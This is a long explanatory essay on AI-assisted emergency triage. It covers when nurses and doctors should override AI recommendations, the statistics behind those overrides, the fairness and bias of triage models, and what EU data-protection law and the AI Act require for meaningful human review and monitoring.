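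The guidance lists what exempt software should show its users, including how the developers tested it, which patients the data came from, and whether any input is missing or unexpected for this patient. A nurse with three to five minutes won't read a validation study summary, but could act on a line noting that the software made its recommendation without a blood pressure. The guidance doesn't cover whether hospitals should show the AI's result before or after a first reading.

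## Deciding when a patient does not fit the rule

An override is a clinician's decision to act against the AI's recommendation. The hard part is knowing when to make one. The software leaves out something about every patient, so an omission alone isn't enough to justify an override.

### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a justified override in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A sociologist uses a formula based on a professor's age, subject and introversion to estimate a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. The sociologist should now drop the 90% estimate, however accurate the formula has been for other professors.

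The broken leg is a good reason to override because the formula leaves it out, nobody can dispute it, and it nearly settles the question by itself. Few facts that clinicians notice meet all three conditions. Mrs Hale's triage record did not mention that her pain went through to her back, but many people with such pain have only strained a muscle.

Meehl also compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas, and the formulas usually did at least as well. The main meta-analysis, *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians in 6% to 16%. More experienced clinicians did no better against the formulas. Clinicians did relatively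 worse when the information included an interview, which is a concern for triage because triage nurses rely on interviews.

Most of these studies compared a clinician working alone with a formula working alone, so they provide little evidence about clinicians who see the formula's answer and change it only occasionally. A study of a few hundred predictions may also include no case in which a rare fact justifies overriding the formula. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) considered clinicians who were free to override a formula, and concluded that these clinicians made so many exceptions that their wrong changes outnumbered their right ones. They thought clinicians might beat the formula by overriding it less often, but had little evidence for this.

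*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The analysis covers 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan, and combinations were most likely to help where people alone outperformed the AI alone. This is a demanding comparison, because a hospital often doesn't know beforehand whether its nurses or its software will do better. The experiments also covered many kinds of task outside medicine.

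### Overriding only when certain

In *Predicting admission at triage*, Cameron and colleagues tested the idea of overriding the rule less often. Triage nurses at one hospital estimated how likely each of 1,829 patients was to need admission. A simple points system, the Glasgow Admission Prediction Score, gave a separate prediction from the triage data.

| | Nurses correct | Score correct |
|---|---|---|
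| All patients | 79.0% | 80.6% |
| Nurse at least 95% certain | 92.4% | about 88% |
| Nurse less certain | 68.9% | 75.1% |

(The 88% follows from the other figures, which also imply that nurses were at least 95% certain about roughly 43% of patients.)

Letting nurses overrule the score when they were at least 95% certain made 82.5% of predictions correct, which was better than the nurses or the score alone. This was a net gain of about 35 correct predictions over the score. The nurses were slightly overconfident, but their certainty was still informative. When they were less certain, the score did clearly better, so a nurse with only a vague doubt would have done better to accept its prediction.

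A much larger comparison found no benefit from adding nurses' opinions to a model's prediction. In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025) asked triage nurses at six New York hospitals to predict, yes or no, whether each patient would need admission. Across 46,912 visits, the nurses were right 81.6% of the time. The model was right 86.7% of the time on its own and 86.2% when the researchers added the nurse's answer as a vote.

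A vote counts the same whether the nurse is certain or guessing, so this experiment could not test Cameron and colleagues' rule. The model had also used the nurse's triage level and written notes. Its predictions already reflected much of what she knew, so her yes-or-no vote could add little.

### What agreement with TriageGO means

The TriageGO study, in which stays became shorter and nurses identified more of the critically ill patients, also examined how often nurses agreed with the software. Nurses saw its recommended level, recorded whether they agreed and then assigned their own level. *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025) quotes the finding that nurses who agreed often generally did better than the AI alone, while those who agreed less always did worse.

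Taylor and colleagues did not assign nurses at random to agree or disagree, so their study doesn't show that nurses should agree more. They acknowledge that the nurses who agreed often may simply have been more skilled.

Skill alone could produce the whole pattern. Suppose two nurses sort patients into urgent and non-urgent without ever looking at the software's answer. The software is right for 80% of patients, the first nurse for 85% and the second for 65%. The nurses' errors are unrelated to the software's.

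| Share of patients | First nurse | Second nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the software | 71% | 59% |
| Disagrees and is right | 17% | 13% |
| Disagrees and is wrong | 12% | 28% |

The software influenced neither nurse, yet the first agrees with it more often than the second does. The first is also more accurate than the software, while the second is less accurate. Making both accept every recommendation would raise the second nurse's accuracy from 65% to 80% but lower the first's from 85% to 80%. Large differences in skill are realistic. *Accuracy of Triage Nurses in Predicting Patient Admissions* found notable variation between nurses at a community emergency department in Ontario.

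A nurse and TriageGO can differ in accuracy only on the patients they disagree about, because when they agree they are either both right or both wrong. If the high-agreement nurses did better than TriageGO on the same patients, they must have been right more often than it was when they overrode it, while the low-agreement nurses must have been right less often than it was. A rule against all overrides would therefore have made the high-agreement nurses less accurate.

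A hospital could test whether the software itself improves nurses' decisions by showing them its recommendations for a random half of patients and hiding them for the rest. Comparing each nurse's results with and without the recommendations would account for differences in skill between nurses.

### Testing a reason to override

Since some overrides help and others do harm, a clinician needs a way to tell a broken leg from a vague doubt. These questions help:

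- Is the fact outside the tool's inputs?
- Is it strong evidence?
- Did it arise after the AI result?
- Is the patient of a kind that was rare in the training data?

Clinicians should not count a fact again if the tool has already used it. The vital signs TriageGO uses are heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature and systolic blood pressure, according to Levin and colleagues. If Mrs Hale's hospital used a tool with the same inputs, her age and normal oxygen would be poor reasons to change its recommendation. But the nurse might measure her blood pressure in both arms and find it much lower in one, which can be a sign of aortic dissection. The tool could not have accounted for this difference, because it takes a single systolic pressure. Her insulin is an intermediate case, because the tool may take into account her diabetes but not how she treats it.

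A fact outside the tool's inputs can still be weak evidence. For example, a nurse may notice that a patient looks very worried. If 40% of seriously ill patients look that worried and 30% of other patients do too, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.3, which is hardly a reason to change the tool's rating.

Anything that happens after the AI result is new information, even if the tool normally uses that kind of information. For example, oxygen saturation is one of TriageGO's inputs, but a reading taken at 5:30 did not affect a triage level assigned at 4:10.

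Rare kinds of patient are harder to deal with, because the recommendation is less reliable for them and the clinician can't tell whether the triage level is too high or too low. Before training their model, Nover and colleagues removed nearly a quarter of all visits because the patient's age was missing or the written record was incomplete. A person who arrives unconscious and without identification may well be the kind of patient they removed. The clinician may not have seen many such patients either, so it is sensible to assess the patient soon, without assuming that the clinician's own guess is better.

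Facts about the department don't belong on this list. Mrs Hale's nurse was leaning towards level 2 but accepted level 3 partly because no bed was free. The lack of a bed affects what staff can do for her, but it isn't evidence of whether something is wrong with her aorta.

### How much a new finding adds

Suppose a tool puts a patient in a low-urgency group in which 3% need admission. The nurse then notices something outside the tool's inputs that has a likelihood ratio of 10 for admission. By Bayes' rule, the odds of admission rise from 3:97 to 30:97, a probability of about 24%.

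The admission rates that Nover and colleagues report for each triage level help to put the 24% in context:

| Triage level | Admission rate | With a finding of ratio 3 | With a finding of ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.6% | 65% | 86% |
| 3 | 16.0% | 36% | 66% |
| 4 | 1.9% | 5.5% | 16% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.8% |

A patient with a 24% chance of admission is more like the average patient at level 3 or even level 2 than one at level 4. A finding with a ratio of 10 raises an average level 4 patient's chance of admission to 16%, the average for level 3, so it could justify moving the patient up one level.

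Admission is only a rough guide to urgency. A patient with a broken hip needs admission but can often wait a while, whereas one with a severe allergic reaction may need treatment within minutes and go home the same day. Ideally, a nurse would know how likely the particular danger she has in mind is at each triage level, but hospitals rarely have that information.

The ratio of 10 must also hold after accounting for the tool's inputs. Laboured breathing might have a ratio of 10 on its own, but patients with laboured breathing usually breathe fast as well, and the tool has already used their breathing rate. If the remaining ratio is 2, the probability rises from 3% to only 5.8%.

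Even with the full ratio of 10, three quarters of the patients with the finding will not need admission. Most justified overrides of this kind will therefore look unnecessary afterwards, and a nurse who judges herself by how often her overrides prove necessary may stop making them.

### Which group the patient belongs to

The calculation began with 3% because that was the rate in the patient's triage group. But every patient also belongs to many other groups, each with a rate of its own. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between them the reference-class problem. A hospital's records might contain these figures for one patient:

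| Group | Patients | Needed admission |
|---|---|---|
| Low urgency | 20,000 | 3% |
| Low urgency, over 55 | 5,000 | 6% |
| Low urgency, over 55, sudden chest pain | 400 | 12% |
| Low urgency, over 55, sudden chest pain, on insulin | 20 | 15% |

All four rates are correct, and this patient belongs to all four groups. The last group resembles her most closely, but its 15% comes from three people out of 20, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 38%. The range for the group of 400 is about 9% to 16%. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist, which here would probably be the 400. Somebody still has to decide what counts as reliable and which details to use to narrow the group. Dropping her age and keeping her insulin use, for example, would produce another group of reasonable size and perhaps a different rate.

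The psychologist Gordon Allport raised a more basic objection in the 1940s. He denied that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. The 80% does describe the group, and nobody has measured it in the individual. But a nurse who rejects group rates altogether still has to predict what will happen to her patient. She will probably rely on the similar patients she remembers, who are also a group, but a smaller one without records.

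A triage model does not have to place a patient in a single group, because it combines what it has learned from many overlapping ones. But it cannot distinguish between patients with the same inputs. *What if AI ran ER triage?* reports that, after nurses began using TriageGO, more young patients received low-urgency levels, and chest pain became more common among low-urgency patients. Both changes may well be right on average. But for a young woman with chest pain whose father died of an aortic dissection, "young patients with chest pain" is the wrong group. TriageGO's inputs do not include family history, so only someone who asks her about it can place her in a better group.

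### When a label should expire

A patient can also stop fitting a label that was reasonable at first. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) tested how well language models revise a triage level as a conversation goes on. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, read 425 simulated nurse-patient conversations based on real emergency records and 50 written by clinicians. Each model gave a level after the first four turns, which contained the main complaint, and again at four later points.

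The researchers scored agreement with the correct level on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and large errors count for more than small ones. With the complete written record, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.70. They scored lower with the conversations, and giving them more of a conversation didn't significantly improve their scores. Deleting the opening complaint changed their scores at every later point, while deleting parts of the later conversation barely changed them. Turning on the models' reasoning modes didn't solve the problem.

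In another test, the models could wait for more information before deciding. Most decided after a quarter or half of the conversation that followed the complaint. Three expert clinicians given 50 of the same conversations tended to wait longer. The clinicians scored 0.887 or higher, and the best model scored 0.295.

The models had detected the later evidence. When the researchers asked Claude and GPT to pick out warning signs from the later turns, both found more in the most urgent cases. But in the four models whose internal probabilities the researchers could read, the probability of the correct triage level fell as the conversation continued, typically to between a half and a sixth of its starting value.

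Srirag and colleagues call this anchoring on the chief complaint. It isn't clear whether the complaint has this influence because it comes first. When the researchers moved it to the end, the models' final scores returned to their usual level, which suggests that the models give the complaint too much weight wherever it appears. But shuffling the whole conversation changed the scores, so order seems to matter too.

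These were general-purpose models responding to instructions, and commercial triage software or newer models may do better. The conversations may also have been easier than real ones, since clinicians agreed on their triage levels more closely than they usually do. That would make the models' poor scores more striking. All six models also rated level 1 patients as less urgent than they were.

Staff should not assume a level is still right just because nobody has changed it or because the software gives the same answer when they run it again. A hospital could make each level expire after a set time, or as soon as a new symptom or abnormal reading appears. The screen would show "level 3 at 4:10, reassessment due" until a nurse reassessed the patient. Srirag and colleagues did not test this, so its benefit is unproven.

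Expiry also takes staff time. If 40 people are waiting and each reassessment takes four minutes, reassessing everyone once an hour would occupy nearly three nurses. Reassessing only ten patients with high-risk complaints would take one nurse 40 minutes of each hour, and new symptoms could still trigger a reassessment for anyone else.

### Raising a level and lowering it

Clinicians need much less evidence to raise a patient's urgency than to lower it, because underestimating urgency can do more harm than overestimating it. The developers of a triage prototype built on a language model accept more precautionary checks to miss fewer life-threatening conditions (INFORMS, 2026).

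Suppose that keeping a patient who needs admission at low urgency does 20 times as much harm as raising the urgency of one who doesn't. Raising the urgency is then worthwhile if the chance of admission is above 1 in 21, or 4.8%. For a patient who starts at 3%, a finding with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 is enough to justify the change. An average level 2 patient in New York starts at 38.6%. To bring that below 4.8%, a finding would have to be about 13 times as common in patients who don't need admission as in those who do.

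This is why the rule of overriding only when 95% certain, which worked well for predicting admissions, would be dangerous for raising triage levels. Cameron and colleagues measured accuracy, which counts both kinds of mistake equally. A nurse who thinks Mrs Hale has a 20% chance of an aortic dissection should not wait to be 95% sure before moving her up.

Raising levels too readily harms other patients, though. Of 1,000 patients in the low-urgency group, 30 need admission. If half of those 30 and 5% of the others have the finding with a ratio of 10, acting on it moves about 64 people up, including 15 of the 30. A weaker finding, with a ratio of 2, might be present in 60% of those who need admission and 30% of the rest. It raises the chance of admission to 5.8%, above the 4.8% threshold, but acting on it would move 309 people up, only 18 of whom need admission. Those 309 would compete for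 beds and doctors with patients already at the higher level.

The harm of an unnecessary upward move therefore grows as the department fills. If missing a patient is only five times as harmful as an unnecessary move on a very busy night, the threshold rises to 17%. The stronger finding, at 24%, still justifies a higher level, but the weaker one doesn't.

Unnecessarily moving a patient to a more urgent category is also easier to correct, because a doctor soon sees the patient, whereas a patient wrongly sent to fast-track may go home before anyone notices the mistake.

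The safest reason to choose a less urgent level than the tool recommends is that one of its inputs was wrong. If the software recommends level 2 because of a heart rate of 130, and the nurse learns that the patient had just run in from the car park, she can measure the heart rate again after a few minutes' rest. If it is now 80, she can enter the new figure and let the software recalculate, though she should still ask why the patient was running.

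## What individual consideration requires in ethics and law

Suppose a triage tool is perfectly calibrated, so that of every 1,000 patients it scores at 3%, exactly 30 turn out to need critical care. A hospital that sends all 1,000 to the waiting room follows a rule that is right for the group, but those 30 will wait too long. They have a fair complaint, rather than just bad luck, if someone could have told them apart from the other 970 when they arrived, for example if the nurse could have done so by asking one more question. They can then say that the hospital owed them individual consideration, which means attention to the facts about them that a rule built on groups leaves out.

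### Two patients with the same score

Mrs Osei, another hypothetical patient, arrives just after Mrs Hale, also with sudden chest pain. The two women match on everything the software uses, so it gives both a 3% risk and level 3. Mrs Osei spent the previous day moving furniture and her chest hurts when she presses on it, while Mrs Hale's pain goes through to her back, but the software's data include none of this.

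The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argued in 2011 that treating people as individuals means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics. On this view, using the 3% does not wrong either woman. The nurse fails Mrs Hale only if he could easily have found out about her back and didn't. Asking where the pain goes takes a few seconds, so that fact was available. A CT scan would show far more, but no department can scan everyone with chest pain. How much the nurse can reasonably find out also depends on the queue. If 40 people are waiting for triage and he spends an extra minute on each, the last of them waits about 40 minutes longer.

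In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), Benjamin Eidelson ties individual treatment to autonomy. He argues that people who judge others should give reasonable weight to how those people have shaped their own lives, and should not treat their choices as determined by their group. A torn aorta isn't a choice, so estimating its likelihood from age and blood pressure shows no disrespect of this kind. His account matters more when the prediction concerns conduct. If a nurse or a model predicts that a patient will exaggerate her pain or leave before treatment, on the grounds that people from her neighbourhood often do, the patient has a legitimate complaint even if the statistic is correct.

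Frederick Schauer replies in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that all judgement relies on generalisation. The nurse who moves Mrs Hale up the queue because of her back pain does so without knowing the state of her aorta. He relies on the fact that patients with such pain have an aortic dissection more often than other patients, so he has reclassified her from a large group into a smaller one. Schauer also defends rules that ignore some real differences between people, because discretion allows prejudice and favouritism.

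A small change to the example supports him. Suppose both women have pain that goes through to the back. Mrs Osei says so at once and insists that something is badly wrong, while Mrs Hale mentions it only if someone asks. A nurse who responds to what patients volunteer will move Mrs Osei up and leave Mrs Hale at level 3. A rule that nurses ask every patient with chest pain where the pain goes would protect Mrs Hale.

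Schauer is right that the nurse's judgement is also a generalisation, but that is no reason to stop at the software's coarser generalisation when one more question would give a finer one. The value of individual attention does not make a hunch reliable, and when overrides improve accuracy is a separate question. The most defensible position, which draws on both sides, is that relevant facts about a patient should be able to affect the decision and should carry the same weight for everyone.

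### Fairness requirements for emergency triage

Davide Battisti and Silvia Camporesi propose five requirements for fair triage in *A proposal for formal fairness requirements in triage emergency departments* (2023): publicity, accessibility, relevance, standardisability and accountability. These requirements concern the procedure and do not specify which patients should go first. The proposal builds on an older framework by Norman Daniels and James Sabin, which *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* summarises in four conditions. Fair-minded people must be able to accept the reasons for a decision as relevant, the public must have access to those reasons, people must be able to challenge the decision, and someone must enforce the other three conditions.

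Applied to AI triage, the five requirements might mean the following:

| Requirement | Possible meaning for AI triage |
|---|---|
| Publicity | The hospital publishes the fact that it uses the software, the thresholds between levels and the reasons for them |
| Accessibility | A patient in the waiting room can find and understand this information |
| Relevance | The inputs and thresholds reflect medical need, and not, for example, the hospital's profit |
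| Standardisability | Patients with the same condition get the same level from any nurse |
| Accountability | A named person answers for the settings, and patients can challenge a level |

Standardisability is the requirement most likely to conflict with individual attention. In *Different emergency departments, different triage systems* (2023), Battisti and Camporesi give the example of patients in Bristol and Leeds with the same condition who might receive different priorities. They accept that nurses will always differ somewhat, but think some of the variation is avoidable.

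Cipriano, Pagnucci and Ghiadoni (2024), in *Assessing triage efficiency in Italy*, measured such variation by giving simulated cases to 87 triage nurses at four hospitals. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement within each hospital ranged from 0.46 to 0.63, which the researchers call "hardly acceptable" for equitable care. Because the cases were simulated, all the nurses had access to the same information about each patient. Removing this kind of variation would therefore not reduce the individual attention patients receive, and software that always assigns the same triage level to the same inputs could help remove it.

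Individual consideration conflicts with consistency when one nurse finds something that another would not have looked for. Suppose Mrs Hale's nurse measures her blood pressure in both arms, finds a large difference and raises her triage priority. A colleague on the next shift measures only one arm, so a similar patient stays at level 3. Forbidding the extra measurement would make the two nurses consistent, but the difference in Mrs Hale's blood pressure would be missed. Requiring it for every patient with sudden chest pain would also make them consistent, though it would take some time. Departments can do this for facts common enough to put on a checklist. For rare ones, they have to choose between letting a nurse act on what she finds and treating every patient with the same score alike.

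Battisti and Mannelli (2025), in *Who decides who goes first?*, usefully distinguish setting criteria from applying them. They argue that treating doctors should not set the criteria, because each doctor's values and biases would then decide who gets scarce care, and similar patients could fare differently. But those doctors should apply the criteria, which requires knowledge of the particular patient. They concede that no criteria will cover every case, and want the remaining discretion kept to a minimum.

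Under this division, the software's threshold is a criterion, because it determines how much danger some patients must accept so that others can go first. Battisti and Mannelli would leave such choices to a political representative with expert advisers. No minister could set the threshold for every product, but a health authority could publish how many unnecessary level 2 ratings it would accept to avoid one missed emergency, and hospitals could derive their thresholds from that. Otherwise, whoever configures the software makes the choice without patients knowing.

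Official guidance has not resolved the conflict between individual consideration and consistency. *Principles for pandemics*, a study of professional guidance in England and Wales during COVID-19, found that the guidance called for staff to respect each patient as a "unique individual" and also to decide consistently. *Ethical Guidance for Hard Decisions* found that many early guidelines on intensive care aimed for both flexibility and consistency. A nurse needs to know which should take priority when the two conflict.

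### Unequal treatment by nurses and by software

The best argument for limiting discretion is that nurses already treat groups differently. In the Californian study, they undertriaged Black patients more often than White patients. But such gaps are hard to interpret. *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026) points out that unequal access to healthcare distorts comparisons of patients with the same complaint. If people without a family doctor bring milder problems to the emergency department, nurses may be right to rate them as less urgent on average.

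*Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025) presents the introduction of TriageGO at several sites as a way to make triage more equitable. Three of the seven authors list an affiliation with the manufacturer, Beckman Coulter Diagnostics. A smaller gap between groups would not be enough to establish the benefit. For example, if undertriage rose from 6% to 9% among White patients and from 8% to 9% among Black patients, the gap would disappear but both groups would be worse off. A more useful figure is the share of seriously ill patients in each group who receive a low-urgency level, especially since nurses using TriageGO assigned many more patients to levels 4 and 5.

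TriageGO's inputs do not include race, so it cannot respond to race directly as a nurse can. However, its inputs do include mode of arrival. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026), Zhang found that White patients at a Boston hospital were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients of similar urgency. A model that treats ambulance arrival as a sign of danger could therefore favour White patients even though race is not an input.

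Researchers can isolate the effect of a single detail more easily when testing software than when observing nurses, by changing only that detail in a written case. Most of this work concerns general-purpose language models, which assign triage levels differently from TriageGO. In *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025) varied sex and race in cases given to seven models. Claude 3 Sonnet rated women as more urgent than men, with an average level of 2.68 compared with 2.95. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant difference by sex or race.

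*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested five newer models on 9,346 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's gender and first name. The triage level differed in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave different levels in 12% of pairs, assigning the less urgent level to the woman in about 8% of all pairs and to the man in about 4%. Among patients with chest pain, the woman received the less urgent level in 91 pairs and the man in 10.

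Much of the rest was inconsistency. When Young and Matthews removed name, age and gender from the cases, DeepSeek still changed its answer in 11.9% of pairs, but no longer favoured men. The two versions of each case should then have been practically identical, so these changes probably occurred because the model answers differently from one run to the next. Another model, Nemotron-3-Super, gave different answers in 63.5% of these pairs. Such inconsistency treats like cases differently without favouring any group. Removing the details cut Gemini-3-Flash's rate of changed answers from 11.7% to 0.5%. Instructing the models to be fair was less dependable, and for two of them it roughly tripled or quadrupled the rate.

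DeepSeek also passed a common fairness test. At each level it assigned, hospitals had admitted women and men at rates within 1.3 percentage points of each other. But this test can easily miss the problem. If 4% of the women at some level belong at another level, and their admission rate differs from the other women's by 30 points, the women's average admission rate changes by only about one point. Admission is also a doctor's decision, so if doctors admit women with heart trouble too rarely, a model that underrates those women can look well calibrated.

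Not every change of triage level is a mistake. Aortic dissection is more common in men, so a man's sex is weak evidence for it. A woman may wait longer than a man with identical symptoms because other women with those symptoms were ill less often. Lippert-Rasmussen's test allows this if the nurse has used all the other information she could reasonably get. But the patient can still object if the software lowered her urgency rating because of her sex and nobody asked a question whose answer would have raised it.

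The case for considering social circumstances is weaker. *Allocation of intensive care resources during an infectious disease outbreak* quotes a typical rule that triage must ignore race, gender, insurance and "other non-clinical factors". In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a similar instruction, then added one non-clinical detail at a time to children's cases. Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, still changed its triage level 16% of the time, and 5% of the time after further training on cases with nurses' triage levels. Larger models and models built for medicine were not reliably more consistent.

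Aljohani and colleagues accept that some of these details can matter if they affect how ill the patient is or how much of the history staff can obtain. For example, when a child's parents need an interpreter, the nurse knows less about the child until the interpreter arrives. That is a reason to be cautious about assigning a low-urgency level, even though the parents' language is not a sign of disease. A model trained to give the same output whether or not the word "interpreter" appears would be more consistent, but it would not account for the missing information.

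### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Decisions that use health data face a stricter test. The hospital needs either explicit consent, which is hard for a patient to give freely in an emergency, or a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it must safeguard the patient's rights in either case.

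In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union weakened the defence a hospital would naturally use, that triage isn't solely automated because a nurse assigns the level. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA would not disclose how it had weighted her data, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case said a low score almost always led to refusal. The EU court also wanted to close a gap in protection, since the bank usually couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA denied making the decision.

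It is settled that a score can count as the decision even when another party acts on it. Applying this to triage is an inference that could fail at several points.

The effect on the patient has to be significant. Guidelines from the European data protection authorities list access to health services as an example. A triage level that adds an hour to the wait of someone with a dissection would surely qualify, but a flag that delays other patients' X-ray reports by two minutes probably would not.

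The nurse also has to draw strongly on the recommendation. Hiding it for a random half of patients would show how much nurses rely on it, which high agreement alone doesn't establish. Mrs Hale's nurse was leaning towards level 2 but accepted a 3, which is better evidence of reliance than any number of cases in which he would have chosen the same level anyway.

The organisations also differ. SCHUFA produced the score and a separate bank used it, whereas a hospital that runs its own software is responsible for both steps. Patients then know whom to ask, so the gap that worried the court is smaller. The ruling also refers to contracts, and emergency care often doesn't depend on one. A court might therefore set the SCHUFA ruling aside and ask only whether the nurse had a genuine part in the decision. The strongest case under Article 22 doesn't depend on that ruling. If a hospital stops reading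 X-rays that software has labelled normal, and sends those patients home without any clinician having looked at the image, the software has made the decision.

### What the AI Act requires, and when

Annex III of the EU's AI Act of 2024 lists emergency healthcare patient triage systems as high-risk. Chest X-ray classifiers are generally high-risk too, because they are medical devices that need an outside body's approval. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, which includes being able to disregard or override the output and staying aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

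None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation also states that the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from specific rules such as those on checking for bias.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
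|---|---|
| GDPR limits on automated decisions | In force since 2018 |
| Measures to support staff's understanding of AI | In force, in a milder form since July 2026 |
| Permission to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias | In force, only where strictly necessary |
| High-risk duties for emergency triage systems | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in medical devices | Start on 2 August 2028 |

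Triage software that is also a medical device could fall under both of the last two rows, so a hospital would be prudent to prepare for the earlier date.

Many tools will be exempt for longer. Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the exemption covers new copies of the same model. A private hospital could therefore buy an old product in 2029 and have none of the duties for high-risk systems. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. Whether a public hospital counts as an authority may depend on how its country organises healthcare.

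Article 86 of the Act gives people the right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system listed in Annex III played in a decision that seriously affected them. The European Union did not postpone this article, so it has applied since August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. It is uncertain whether a patient can use the right before then.

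British hospitals, including those in several of the trials described earlier, come under the United Kingdom's own data protection law and are not bound by SCHUFA or the AI Act. The American device rules mainly govern what manufacturers may sell, and give patients no comparable right to human review.

### What a meaningful review needs

European hospitals that want to stay outside Article 22 must ensure that clinicians meaningfully review the AI's triage decisions. The data protection authorities' guidelines require human involvement to be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In an emergency department, clinicians therefore need enough time and information to assess the patient, and the authority to overrule the AI.

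The time for review has to come before the decision takes effect. A radiologist who checks an X-ray hours later can correct the report, but the patient has already spent those hours in the wrong place. A triage nurse can do a real review if the software saves her some time. If the hospital responds by giving each nurse more patients, she may do no more than click to approve the software's recommendation.

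The nurse needs to know which information the software used, which information it lacked, and how often it is wrong for patients at that triage level. Mrs Hale's nurse saw a line about the patient's age and oxygen reading. A line stating that the software had no information about where the pain spread would have prompted the nurse to ask that crucial question.

Authority means that the nurse must be able in practice to depart from the recommendation. Mrs Hale's nurse was free to choose level 2, but doing so would have seemed pointless with no bed available. Software design can also discourage overrides. If accepting takes one click and overriding takes a minute of typing, a nurse with 20 people waiting has a reason to accept that has nothing to do with the patient. Yet accountability requires a record of why two patients with the same score received different levels. Having the nurse complete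 a short list of reasons whether she accepts or overrides would keep this record without favouring either choice.

Patients need a way to start a review themselves, because often only they know the missing fact. They need it during the visit, since a formal complaint a month later can't help someone with a torn aorta. If the nurse had told Mrs Hale that software had helped to set her place in the queue, that its only information about her pain was what he had typed, and that she could ask him to look again, she might have mentioned her back before five o'clock.

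## Checking clinicians' judgement after the tool is in use

When Mrs Hale's triage nurse accepted level 3 against his first inclination, the hospital's log recorded an agreement, as it does for patients he would have placed at level 3 anyway. A hospital therefore needs data beyond the log to find out whether clinicians still judge for themselves, and manufacturers rarely plan to supply it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after release.

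### Three doctors with the same classifier

Suppose three doctors each read 1,000 X-rays for one yes-or-no finding, using a classifier that is right on 900 of them. The first doctor accepts every result, the second overrides 100 results with some skill, and the third overrides 100 at random.

| | Accepts everything | Overrides with skill | Overrides at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 91% | 82% |
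| Agreement with the AI | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement when the AI is right | 100% | 95% | 90% |
| Agreement when the AI is wrong | 100% | 45% | 90% |
| Overrides that proved correct | – | 55 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

The skilled doctor has nearly the same accuracy as the one who accepts everything the tool suggests, which can be done without looking at any X-rays. The skilled doctor also has the same overall agreement as the one who decides at random. The differences between the doctors appear in the last three rows of the table.

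Random overrides are correct as often as the AI is wrong, which here is 10% of the time. A doctor's overrides must be correct more often than that to show any ability to spot the AI's errors, and more than 50% of the time to improve accuracy. The 50% standard is wrong for a nurse who raises triage levels, because even a justified increase usually turns out to have been unnecessary.

Agreement with wrong results doesn't by itself measure the AI's influence. The skilled doctor accepted 45 wrong results, but if he would have made 40 of those mistakes unaided, the AI misled him only five times.

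A hospital that saved time by reviewing only the disagreements would miss half of the skilled doctor's 90 errors, which are on X-rays where he and the AI agreed. For the same reason, *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), which discusses software that checks other clinical AI, recommends sampling the outputs that the checker accepts as well as those it rejects. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates the introduction of these tools in English hospitals, describes following up disagreements as useful but difficult, because hospitals struggle to capture the data in live use.

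### Patients on either side of a threshold

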